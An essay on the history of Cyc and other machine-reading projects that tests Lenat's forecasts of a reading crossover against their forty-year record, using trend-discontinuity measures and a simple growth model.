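# Encyclopedic machine-reading projects and what their record says about forecasts of sudden AI capability

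## Knowledge bases, machine reading and what counts as a sudden gain

Since 1984 several research groups have tried to give computers the general knowledge that people use in everyday life, at first by typing it in and later by writing programs that extract it from text. The longest-running effort is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started in September 1984 at MCC, a computer research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat (1989) answered the title question of *When Will Machines Learn?* with a date he called tongue-in-cheek, "September 1, 1994."

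That was ten years after Cyc's start, and the event he had in mind was a change in how the system acquired knowledge. Until then, people would write it by hand. Cyc held about half a million entries in 1989. Lenat expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again, or some fifty million, by the end of 1994. At roughly that size he forecast a crossover, when adding knowledge by reading would become cheaper than adding it by hand. Cyc would then learn "mostly on its own and from online texts". He reasoned that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so a program that starts with very little learns slowly.

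### From a sentence to a conclusion

An example from Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, shows the parts of such a system. Take the sentence "A person sees their daughter take her first step." Any reader can tell that the person is probably smiling, though the sentence contains no smile. Before a program can reach the same conclusion, someone has to turn the sentence into logic. With p for the person, d for the daughter, e for the event and ∧ for "and", it becomes, slightly shortened:

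Person(p) ∧ daughter(p, d) ∧ sees(p, e) ∧ action(e, Walking) ∧ performer(e, d)

A further clause rules out any earlier event in which d walked. The program also needs rules that lead from walking to smiling, and Lenat and Marcus supply six: people love their children; a daughter is one of a person's children; someone who sees an event knows who did what; a first step is a significant accomplishment; finding out that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy; and happy people smile. Each rule also has a logical form. The first is "for every x and y, if x is a person and the parent of y, then x loves y."

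These facts and rules form a very small knowledge base, which is a store of information that a program can query and reason over. Each fact or rule is an assertion. The ontology is the system of categories and relations that the assertions use, such as Person, Walking, daughter and performer. The inference engine is the program that derives new conclusions from the assertions. Here it begins by assuming that p is not smiling. It combines the rule about daughters with the rule about love to get "people love their daughters", applies this to p and d, and reaches a contradiction after about half a dozen more steps. It concludes that p is smiling, and the chain of steps explains why. Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument and not a proof, because the rules hold only by default and some parents do not smile.

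In this case two people wrote the logic. Machine reading automates that step by using a program to convert ordinary text into knowledge that a program can use. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, summarized the sequence on a lecture slide as text, then assertions, then inferences.

Information extraction is a more modest task. It pulls simple structured facts, such as "X is the capital of Y", out of text. *Open Information Extraction from the Web*, by Banko, Cafarella and colleagues, describes the traditional form, in which a program might collect the place and time of each seminar from a set of announcements. Someone must name every relation of interest and then write rules or label examples for it, so the labour grows in proportion to the number of relations. The paper's open version needs no list of relations and gathers whatever ones it finds in a single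 pass over the text.

A machine-reading program's precision is the share of its extracted facts that are correct. If it stores 100 facts and 80 are true, its precision is 80 percent. Semantic drift is the spread of errors when a program trains on its own mistaken extractions. For example, a program that wrongly classifies the Sahara as a country may infer that "crossing the" comes before the name of a country, and then misclassify other deserts as countries.

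Machine reading can extract only what people have written down, and writers leave out much of what a reader needs to know because it is too obvious. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the examples that a person has to be awake to eat and that nobody can remember events that have not happened yet. Lenat thought such statements were unlikely to appear even in children's books, which is one reason Cyc's staff began by entering knowledge by hand.

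This vocabulary does not describe the language models behind today's chatbots well. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and stores its knowledge in numerical weights. It has no list of assertions to count, and nobody designs an ontology for it.

### Why expert systems were brittle and costly to fill

Cyc's founders were reacting to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that used if-then rules to imitate a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. Many useful tasks needed relatively few rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, put the figure at 50 to 1,000 for a competent program, and about as many again to get most of the way to full expertise. Such a program could perform very well inside its field but failed badly just outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum suggested that a program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old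 car with reddish spots on its body.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, traced this brittleness to the rules themselves. Suppose a doctor enters the rule that if a patient, asked in an interview "Do you have x?", answers yes, then the patient has x. The rule looks sensible to people because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program has only the names, so to it the rule is equivalent to "if F083(A, B, C) returns D, conclude F002(B, C)". Nothing in those symbols allows for a patient who lies about drug use, misunderstands the question or misremembers. The builders have to add each exception by hand, often after a wrong diagnosis has exposed it, and revise the list as social attitudes change.

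Lenat and colleagues wanted Cyc to work out such exceptions from general knowledge. If the knowledge base contains the assertion that communication requires a listener who understands and a speaker who wants to communicate, the program can negate each condition to produce a list of ways the interview might mislead.

The same lack of general knowledge made expert systems expensive to build. Knowledge acquisition, or getting knowledge into a system, meant interviewing specialists, running test cases and patching the rules after every error. Little of this work carried over to the next system, because each team simplified time, space and belief to suit its own task. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of a program that schedules machines in a factory. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, a worker can see that the machine will still take large parts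 but that small ones may fall through. The program can't work this out, because its builders chose a level of detail that leaves out the base plate.

Cyc was an attempt to do the work of encoding knowledge once, for everybody. Under the 1985 plan, a small team would encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, each of a different type, along with the common sense needed to understand them. A larger staff would then add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying and editing existing entries. For instance, they would enter Britannia metal by copying the entry for pewter and changing what differed. At a paragraph per person per day, Lenat and colleagues estimated that the work would take about 150 person-years.

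### Three meanings of "sudden"

A forecast of sudden progress may refer to a jump above the trend, a lasting change in growth rate, or a threshold past which a system becomes useful. People often treat these as the same, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another.

A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of technology as a guide to what to expect from AI. It calls a jump moderate if it equals between ten and a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals more. It also calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was regular enough to make the break clear. The first nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

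A change in growth rate is a speed-up that lasts, with or without a jump. The doubling time of Western European book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. Sometimes a jump and a change in growth rate happen together. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductors by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then climbed by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. AI that helps to build better AI would count as a change in growth rate. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts points out that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though a steep enough acceleration would look much like one.

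The threshold sense concerns what people can do with a system, which can change suddenly even when the system improves steadily. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote of a "Competence Threshold", below which each added piece of knowledge is more useful than the one before and above which new knowledge mostly helps with rare cases. A team that adds rules at a steady pace could therefore see few results for a long time and then have a working program. The economist Robin Hanson, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, expects AI to advance mostly through many small improvements, but still asks when it will reach the level "where it's good enough". Current warnings about AI also use the idea. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, places one possible threshold at the point where AIs can build smarter AIs, which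 would also involve a change in growth rate.

Lenat's 1994 crossover has the same form. Growth is supposed to speed up once the system has a certain amount of knowledge. This doesn't require a jump, since the knowledge base can stay the same size on the day when adding knowledge by reading becomes less work than typing it in.

### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* contains a worked example. Some measure of capability has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new system now scores 800. The gain is 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. In general:

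jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

The "one jump" column below extends that example, and the other two columns are invented for comparison.

| Year | Steady progress | One jump | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 580 | 580 | 580 |
| 5 | 590 | 590 | 590 |
| 10 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 15 | 610 | 800 | 620 |
| 20 | 620 | 810 | 640 |
| 25 | 630 | 820 | 660 |

In the faster-growth column, the gain at year 15 is 20 units. At the earlier rate this would have taken ten years instead of five, so the jump is only five years, and AI Impacts does not report jumps of less than ten. Yet the growth rate has permanently doubled, and if both trends continue, this column catches up with the one-jump column at year 105. Now suppose customers find the system worth buying once it scores 625. With steady progress, it passes that score between years 20 and 25. Customers would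 see this as the arrival of something new, even though the measured jump is zero throughout.

The measure depends on judgement about the earlier trend. AI Impacts usually assumes a straight line or an exponential curve, and it accepts a new, faster trend only after two surprises in a row. The choice of curve can greatly change the result. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. The method does not work for a quantity that starts from zero, because any gain then equals infinitely many years of earlier progress, so AI Impacts treats such first appearances separately.

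Knowledge-base projects count assertions differently, so their totals are not directly comparable, and a larger total does not necessarily mean a better system. In 1995 Lenat called the precise number of assertions a red herring. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations with a thousand specific rules and one general assertion that occupations are mostly unconnected. Its staff could have written a million more rules, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", and added almost nothing. The natural measure for the crossover is the cost of adding a correct assertion by reading compared with the cost of adding one by hand.

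### The projects

The projects differ most in where their knowledge came from. In Project Halo, funded by the company Vulcan, AI specialists first encoded 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus. The next stage, described in *Project Halo Update*, was AURA, a system that let experts in physics, chemistry and biology enter the knowledge themselves. NELL, the program that Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues present in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010), drew on the web. Mitchell writes in *Never Ending Language Learning* that its inputs also included a ready-made ontology, about a dozen examples for each category and relation, and occasional help from human trainers. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid three large teams to work on machine reading. Israel, who led one of the teams, recalls in *Machine Reading* (2015) that the work was planned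 for five years but ended after three. Watson, from IBM, and Aristo, from the Allen Institute for AI, combined many methods.

| Project | Dates | Source of knowledge | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | From 1984 | Hand entry, with reading to follow | Cure brittleness and make new knowledge easier to add |
| KnowItAll group, including open information extraction | From 2003 | Web text | Acquire knowledge automatically, on a large scale |
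| Project Halo | Reports in 2004 and 2010 | Science syllabuses, encoded by hand | A "Digital Aristotle" that answers science questions |
| DARPA Machine Reading | 2009 to about 2012 | Factual English text of almost any kind | Programs that understand such text |
| NELL | From January 2010 | The web, plus a starting ontology and examples | Extract more facts every day, and read better than the day before |
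| Watson | Televised contest in 2011 | Reference works, news and other stored text | Beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| Aristo | From the mid-2010s | Text, tables and extracted facts | Pass school science exams |

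## Why researchers expected reading to accelerate

Lenat explained the 1994 date most fully in a 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build some of the first expert systems. The two reasoned step by step from what makes a program competent to how fast it can learn.

### From knowledge to faster learning

Lenat and Feigenbaum called their starting point the Knowledge Principle. It holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it has about that task, including facts, methods and rules of thumb. Many early AI researchers had instead considered the reasoning method more important. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that knowledge often contains the results of a search that someone has already done. Most people know about electricity, for example, though few have flown a kite in a thunderstorm. A program with only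 general methods has to repeat the search every time, which takes far too long for hard problems.

They also proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no undiscovered reasoning method. In their view, researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough for knowledge to be the bottleneck. Similarly, they said that researchers had "in a sense" cracked the problem of understanding language and mainly lacked a large enough store of facts about the world. This matters because if reading also requires better methods, a bigger knowledge base won't by itself make a program a better reader. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the false hopes of colleagues who wanted a simple theory of intelligence.

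Their next step was the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that people in unfamiliar situations fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects. An engineer with a faulty circuit of an unknown type can apply general electronics, look for a break as a plumber would look for a leak, switch the device off and on, or hit it. Expert systems were brittle because they had no such knowledge to fall back on.

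Reading constantly requires this breadth of knowledge. The grammar of "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" allows the statue to be flying, and a reader rules this out by knowing how big the statue is and how people travel. The word "pen" means an enclosure in "The box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "The ink is in the pen". Metaphors make reading harder still. Lenat and Feigenbaum found a "battle", a "crippling" bond and a court that "dismantled" a protection in two sentences of that day's lead story in the *Wall Street Journal*, about the oil company Texaco. Programmers could supply the knowledge needed for any one passage, but they would have to add more for the next page.

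From this they concluded that learning itself takes knowledge, so a program that starts with little will learn little. They compared such a program to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. Lenat and colleagues had described the mechanism in 1985, borrowing a remark by Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT. Minsky thought that people seldom learn something wholly new, and instead find the most similar thing they already know and note the differences. The more a system knows, the more likely it is to have a close match and the less it has to add, and each sentence it understands then helps it understand others.

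Lenat and Feigenbaum addressed the obvious objection that babies seem to start from nothing and learn a great deal. They answered that evolution has given newborns brains suited to learning useful facts and senses that filter the world for meaning, and that people also spend years learning. In his 1989 editorial, Lenat considered modeling a machine on a baby. Researchers could work out everything that evolution has built into a child, put it into a machine with a suitable body, and let the machine bump into walls and go to kindergarten. He preferred what he called priming the pump, which meant writing down the tens of millions of things that a newspaper reporter assumes every reader knows. After that, he expected to teach the system much like a pupil, with graded readings, questions and a helpful metaphor at the hard parts.

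### Three curves and a thirty-year plan

Lenat and Feigenbaum summed up the argument in a graph. The horizontal axis shows how much a system knows, and the vertical axis shows how fast it can acquire more. Each curve represents one way of acquiring knowledge.

The curve for hand-coding is nearly flat, and the researchers weren't sure which way it would tilt. Finding the entries related to a new fact takes longer in a large knowledge base, perhaps in proportion to the logarithm of its size, but a large base is also more likely to contain a similar entry that staff can copy and edit. The curve for learning through language starts low and rises above the one for hand-coding once the system has enough knowledge to interpret what it is told. The curve for discovery, where the system works things out for itself, also starts low and keeps getting steeper.

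A vertical line on Lenat and Feigenbaum's graph marks the frontier of human knowledge. Learning by hand-coding and learning through language both fall to zero there, because nobody knows any further facts to supply. Only discovery continues past the line, and Lenat and Feigenbaum did not know whether its curve would bend up or down. They placed every program written by then close to the left edge, where the learning curve is almost horizontal.

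The graph gave them a plan for three decades. People would first build a broad knowledge base by hand. Once it held enough, the system would grow faster by reading and by absorbing databases. When it reached the frontier, it would have to do research of its own. (Present-day arguments about AI speeding up AI research concern a version of this last stage.)

They estimated that the hand-built part would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade, and would produce a base of "under a million frames". A frame is a record for one concept, with slots for its properties. A million frames would work out to 5,000 per person per year, or around 20 per working day, at $50 each.

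The figure of a million came from three rough calculations:

- The Cyc team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames per article, which gives 900,000.
- A Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary started from 200,000 words, with one frame per word in each of a few languages. This comes to a million if "a few" means five.
- Minsky assumed that a person stores four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Over the roughly 200,000 hours before the age of 21, that makes 800,000.

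The close agreement between the estimates, which Lenat and Feigenbaum called independent, is weaker support than it looks because each estimate counts something different. One counts the contents of a reference book, another counts words, and Minsky's counts everything a person remembers, much of which, as Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out, concerns that person's own home, family and friends. They also mentioned that counting brain connections, or the pixels in mental images, gives much larger numbers, which they set aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories.

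Later estimates were higher, but they also used different units. Minsky estimated that perhaps a thousand common words each link to thousands of other concepts, which already makes millions of units of knowledge. In *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine*, he estimated about a million items for each important area of life and "a few dozen millions" in all. Lenat expected Cyc to hold fifty million entries by the end of 1994, which is in the same range. His figure may also be consistent with the one from 1987, since a million frames with fifty entries each would make fifty million.

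These numbers don't show where reading should take off, so Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that point with a separate argument about conversation. Communication breaks down if a listener often fails to recognize the concepts a speaker mentions. They guessed that a system would need 20 to 50 percent of what everybody knows to keep up. This estimate assumes that useful concepts are spread evenly through human knowledge. They said this might well be wrong and that the way to find out was to build the knowledge base.

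### When a crossover speeds up growth

The curves can be turned into an equation. Let K be the number of correct assertions in the knowledge base. Suppose one team adds assertions by hand at a rate of h per year. Another team, with the same budget, runs a reading program and corrects its mistakes, and adds r(K) per year. Writing r(K) instead of r allows the reading rate to depend on how much the system already knows. The knowledge base then grows at the rate

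dK/dt = h + r(K)

Since the two teams cost the same, the crossover comes at the size where r(K) = h.

Whether growth speeds up is a different question. If h is constant, differentiating the equation gives

d²K/dt² = r′(K) × dK/dt

Here r′(K) is the slope of the reading curve, or how much the yearly reading rate changes with each assertion added to the knowledge base. While the base is growing, its growth accelerates if the slope is positive, stays steady if it is zero, and slows if it is negative. The crossover depends instead on the curve's height.

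Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Let h be 100,000 assertions a year, about Cyc's average pace up to 1989, and let the knowledge base start empty. The table compares four reading curves. In the constant case, reading takes slightly less work than hand entry from the beginning. The other three cross over at one million assertions. Sizes and growth are in millions of assertions.

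| Reading rate per year | Crossover | Size, year 5 | Size, year 10 | Size, year 15 | Yearly growth at year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 120,000 | From the start | 1.10 | 2.20 | 3.30 | 0.22 |
| Proportional to K: 0.1 × K | Year 6.9 | 0.65 | 1.72 | 3.48 | 0.45 |
| Faster than K: K² ÷ 10,000,000 | Year 7.9 | 0.55 | 1.56 | 14.10 | 20 |
| Levelling off: 150,000 × K ÷ (K + 500,000) | Year 6.2 | 0.77 | 1.81 | 2.93 | 0.23 |

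With a constant reading rate, the knowledge base grows by 220,000 assertions every year. Reading is faster than hand entry throughout, but growth does not accelerate. Total growth can even slow as reading overtakes hand entry. Suppose reading adds a steady 80,000 assertions a year while hand entry falls from 100,000 to 70,000, because staff need longer to find their way around a larger base. Reading is now faster than hand entry, but total growth has dropped from 180,000 assertions a year to 150,000.

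When the reading rate is proportional to K, growth accelerates. The size after t years is 1,000,000 × (e^(0.1t) − 1), so the curve soon becomes close to exponential. Yearly growth is 100,000 at the start, 200,000 at the crossover and about 450,000 at year 15. The curve has no break at the crossover, so someone looking at a plot of the size could not pick it out.

Only the curve that rises faster than K produces anything like a take-off. The knowledge base's size is then 1,000,000 × tan(0.1t), which becomes infinite shortly before year 16, though in practice text or computing power would run out first. Even in this case, the crossover comes about eight years before the explosion, and at year 10 this knowledge base is still the smallest of the four.

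In the levelling-off case, reading helps a lot at first and then approaches a ceiling of 150,000 a year. Growth has already doubled by the crossover and can rise by only another quarter after that. Yet in year 5 this knowledge base is larger than either of the two that later overtake it, so a project's early size is a poor guide to which curve it is on. Lenat and Feigenbaum also built a ceiling into their graph, since reading stops at the frontier of human knowledge. Their forecast requires r(K) to rise steeply for a long stretch before that point.

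The equation also treats all knowledge as alike, which could hide a break in the loop. To read a text, a program needs the common sense that its writer left out. Suppose the reading rate depends only on common sense, which people enter by hand, while reading adds only the facts that texts state. Once people stopped entering common sense, the knowledge base would keep growing, but the system would read no faster. For the loop to work, reading must supply the kind of knowledge that makes further reading easier.

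### What the early evidence measured

Lenat and Feigenbaum's best evidence for the Knowledge Principle was Dendral, a Stanford program from the 1960s that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory data. In one example, it had to find every structure with the formula C20H43N. Using only rules about what fits in three-dimensional space, the program had 42,867,912 candidates. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by the weights of their fragments, left 1,284,792, and basic chemical principles left 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data then reduced the list to one.

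Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that one could instead try to speed up a blind search with 43 million processors. The example strongly supports the claim that knowledge can replace search. It also shows how uneven the returns can be, since the basic principles removed only about a sixth of the remaining candidates and the resonance rules removed all but one of the rest. But because human experts supplied the rules, the example measures how performance depends on knowledge, not how quickly a program that knows more can learn.

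AM comes closer. Lenat wrote it in the mid-1970s to look for interesting mathematical concepts without a given target. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to take a function with two inputs of the same kind and make the inputs equal, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Another was to look at extreme cases, and AM arrived at the primes by sorting numbers according to how few divisors they have. It then conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorization.

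AM's progress then slowed. Lenat (1981), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, counted how many of its new concepts were acceptable, meaning that mathematicians already had a name for them and AM had made a non-trivial conjecture about them. He also restarted the program after its 200th new concept with one extra heuristic, to see how much this would help.

| Stage | New concepts | Acceptable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
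| First 200 concepts | 200 | 125 | 62.5% |
| Continued without changes | 300 | 29 | 9.7% |
| Continued with a rule against linking primes to addition | 289 | 29 | 10.0% |
| Continued with a rule favouring links to the operations that define a concept | 247 | 27 | 10.9% |

This is a measured learning rate, and it fell as the program's stock of concepts grew. Lenat attributed the decline to AM's use of set theory heuristics in number theory, where it wasted effort on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. When he gave it a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, it soon bogged down in the same way, though adding geometry heuristics delayed this. He estimated that a few tens of new heuristics would restore the original rate for the next few hundred concepts.

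On this interpretation, AM partly supports the idea that knowledge speeds up learning, if it is the right kind of knowledge. Adding heuristics helped a little, though a person had to write them, and adding concepts alone did not help. The experiment tested mathematical discovery and involved no text, so it has no direct bearing on the reading curve.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was meant to find its own heuristics. In *EURISKO*, published in 1983, Lenat recalled that the first results were terrible "time after time", and he blamed the way the program stored its rules. AM wrote concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. Heuristics took far more code, and small changes usually ruined them. Lenat split each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which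 cut the average piece from 60 lines to three, and Eurisko began to produce a high percentage of valid rules. He now thought that AM, too, had slowed because its definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page.

By 1987 Lenat had another explanation. He and Feigenbaum wrote that AM and Eurisko were "ultimately doomed" by how little they knew to begin with, and that the real limit was the lack of "a massive fraction of consensus reality". Lenat (1983) had already pointed out in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that people notice patterns by comparing them with a rich store of facts and images, which programs do not have. But he had not tested the idea on either program, for example by giving it a body of general knowledge and counting what it discovered.

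The change of diagnosis drew criticism at the time. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an online AI digest, Dietterich (1987) noted that Lenat had by then blamed AM's failure on missing heuristics, on representation and on missing world knowledge, without rigorously testing any of these explanations. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, suspected that none of them was right about AM's success. He proposed that AM's basic operations happened to generate a space so full of interesting mathematics that almost any search would find some. As evidence he cited a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, which tried out a set of operations by brute force and rediscovered multiplication, square roots, logarithms and much else. If Dietterich was right, AM probably slowed because it had left the rich part of the space, and common sense about everyday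 life would not have helped.

Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) also drew a different lesson from Eurisko than the one Lenat had by then adopted. It emphasized that such a program needs a close fit between the form of its expressions and their meaning. That same year, Lenat and Feigenbaum presented the two programs as evidence for building a huge knowledge base, but other researchers could reasonably read the same history as evidence about representation or about mathematics.

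The remaining evidence came from Cyc. Lenat reported in 1989 that as the knowledge base grew, "it requires less and less work to enter each new fact". At first, each new fact had seemed to require more work. Staff couldn't enter the fact that an animal lays its eggs in water until eggs and water were in the system, and those needed further concepts in turn. Over time, more of the necessary concepts were already there. Cyc also helped its staff by guessing values as they copied and edited entries, and by pointing out conflicts and gaps.

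Lenat gave no figures for this, although the team had earlier chosen a good measure, the number of new common-sense frames each article required. Lenat and colleagues wrote in 1985 that an average article required dozens, and they expected the number to level off at about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. They said that if the number didn't fall, that would be an interesting finding about common sense, and the knowledge base might keep exploding in size.

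Even if the 1989 report gave figures, they would describe h, the rate of hand entry, and not r(K), the rate of reading. Easier hand entry speeds up total growth, but it also delays the crossover because reading has to be faster to overtake it. In the proportional case above, doubling h to 200,000 assertions a year moves the crossover from one million assertions to two million.

The forecast in the same editorial relied heavily on this kind of speed-up. Growing from five million entries in mid-1990 to fifty million at the end of 1994 would require adding about ten million a year, a hundred times Cyc's average pace up to then, and all of that growth would have to come before the crossover.

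None of this evidence measured the slope of r(K). A direct test would have run one reading program on the same articles with knowledge bases of different sizes, such as 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 assertions, and measured the correct assertions gained per hour of staff time. A rate that rose with each doubling would have been a reason to expect acceleration, and the size of the rise would have helped show what kind of acceleration to expect.

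The theory gave little reason to try this early, since it put every existing program on the flat part of the curve. It could also explain disappointing results. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues wrote that if connecting Cyc to other AI programs failed to improve them, Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve". They also wrote that they would need to rethink the whole project if they could not represent one article of each of the roughly 400 types within a few years. But that tested whether people could write the knowledge down, and researchers could pass the test without learning anything about reading.

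Lenat and Feigenbaum ended with a list of six statements, ordered from the one they believed most strongly to the one they believed least. The need for specific knowledge came first, followed by the need for breadth. The fifth statement was that, with a large knowledge base, the fastest way to learn would be reading, and later discovery. The last was the timetable, which allowed about a decade each for hand-coding and reading and ended in a system with human-level breadth and depth. They called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming, the basis for the three-stage plan moderate, and the evidence that anyone could carry it out by the end of the century only "suggestive". Two decades from Cyc's start in 1984 would have ended in 2004, after that date.

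## Cyc's forecasts and its forty-year record

Cyc's first published plan, from 1985, set dates for encoding an encyclopedia by hand but none for learning from text. Lenat and colleagues wanted to encode their sample of 400 articles first and then the other 30,000 or so between 1988 and 1993. They mentioned machine reading mainly as a fallback. If the encoding fell far behind, they thought it might help to connect Cyc to a language program that could read some of the remaining articles. In 1989 Lenat made reading the goal and gave it a date, and he set new dates in 1995 and 2001.

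### From an encyclopedia article to assertions

The first article the team encoded was about coke, the fuel. It opens with the phrase "hard, gray, porous fuel substance with a high carbon content". Staff began by putting what the phrase states into a frame.

| Words in the article | Slot in the frame | Value |
|---|---|---|
| fuel substance | kind of | solid fuel substance |
| gray | color | gray |
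| high carbon content | ingredients | carbon, in high abundance |
| hard | hardness | high |
| porous | porosity | high |

The rest of the article explains that coke is what remains after heating bituminous coal without air, and that blast furnaces use it to extract metal from ore. Staff made separate frames for these two processes, coking and smelting. Every new slot and value, such as hardness or heating, also needed its own frame, so encoding three sentences took dozens of frames.

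The team then tried questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer, and found that the entry called coke hard without saying compared with what. Coke is hard compared with coal but not with diamonds, so staff changed the entry to say that it is hard for a solid fuel. The phrase "small wings", in an article about grebes, a kind of water bird, was harder to interpret. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings, including wings that are short in absolute length, short for a water bird, or short relative to the grebe's other body parts. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller in proportion to its body than those of other water birds.

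Staff also moved each fact to the most general concept for which it was true. Nearly all of their long description of irrigation turned out to apply to transporting anything, so the irrigation frame kept only the pipes, ditches and energy sources. Staff then quickly added frames for evaporation, cloud formation and rain, since each also moves something from one place to another. In this small case, existing knowledge made new knowledge easier to add, though people still had to enter it.

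Next, staff wrote down what the article's author had left out, such as that each half of a broken piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that a fuel usually gets used up as it releases its energy, and that industrial processes generally turn out things worth more than what went in. Lenat and colleagues were surprised by how much of this knowledge concerned economics and human motives. Articles about people needed even more of that kind of knowledge. A reader of "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" assumes that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To make the same inference, Cyc needed facts about fame, rivalry and communication between European countries, and about why people pass on news. The team eventually drew a tree of human goals with survival and emotional well-being at the top.

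In 1985 the team assumed that it would identify most common sense while working through the first few hundred articles. Within a few years, its main job had become capturing the knowledge that writers leave unstated, a change that Lenat called going "from the black to the white", or from the ink on a page to the space around it. The change made sense given what the articles had shown, but the project could no longer finish by completing a known number of articles, because nobody has a list of everything that writers leave out.

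### Contexts and the time each rule took

Frames work well for recording the properties of a single thing but badly for much else. Lenat's examples from 1995 were "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things at once, and "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", which puts a wish inside a belief. Around 1990 the team switched to a richer logical language and entered its knowledge again. In this language, "John gave Mary a book" becomes several assertions: there is an event, John is its sender, Mary is its receiver and the book is the object given. Because the event has its own name, staff can later add that it took place in August or in a library without rewriting anything.

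A second change dealt with assertions that are true only under certain conditions. For example, you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, but this isn't true in the dark or during heart surgery. The team therefore placed each assertion in one or more contexts, also called microtheories, each with its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that the people involved are healthy and awake. The knowledge base could then hold contradictory statements, as long as they were in different contexts.

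Contexts also slowed entry. Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts in 1995 and more than 20,000 by 2010, some of them 50 levels deep in the hierarchy. Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran, who studied the version of Cyc for outside researchers, reported that choosing the right context could easily take a trained specialist several minutes.

Lenat later estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including drawing it out of people, debugging it and testing it. At that speed, a person working 2,000 hours a year would finish 1,500 rules, and a million rules would take 667 person-years. But Lenat reported in 1995 that a million assertions had taken about 100 person-years, or 12 minutes each. Most of them must have been simpler than the rules behind his 80-minute estimate, as "Surgeons are doctors" is. The average time per assertion can therefore fall a lot just because staff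 are entering easier ones.

### The forecasts and what followed

Some of the forecasts below come from Lenat's papers. Others come from books and interviews that Yuxi Liu, a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley, collected for *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), an openly critical essay.

| Made in | Forecast | What happened | What had moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 | The team stopped working towards a number of articles | (first forecast) |
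| 1989 | Fifty million entries by the end of 1994, with reading cheaper than hand entry at about that size | About one million assertions in 1995, nearly all by hand | The unit, from articles to entries, and the goal, from typing to reading |
| 1989–1990 | Reading by 1995, with 10 to 50 percent of common sense in place | No crossover | The threshold, now a share of common sense |
| 1991 | Break-even at about ten million facts in 1994 or 1995 | No crossover, and about a tenth of the facts | The threshold, down from fifty million |
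| 1995 | Reading and machine learning within ten years, with a million assertions as the critical mass | In 2006, a system that turned English into logic was right about half the time | The date, by ten years, and the threshold, down to one million |
| 2001 | Ten million assertions in 2002, a hundred million by 2007 and all human knowledge by 2011 | About 15 million in 2015 | The date, the threshold (up to a hundred million) and the method, now volunteers |
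| 2015–2016 | Cyc 95 percent "primed" and essentially done | Staff still checked every assertion by hand in 2023 | The threshold, down to about 16 million, with no date |

The 1989 forecast is the easiest to check because it gives a size, a date and an event. In 1995 Cyc had 100,000 concepts with about ten assertions each, or about a fiftieth of the predicted fifty million entries. If the prediction meant a million concepts with fifty entries each, as the 1987 plan suggests, Cyc had a tenth of the concepts and about a fifth of the entries per concept.

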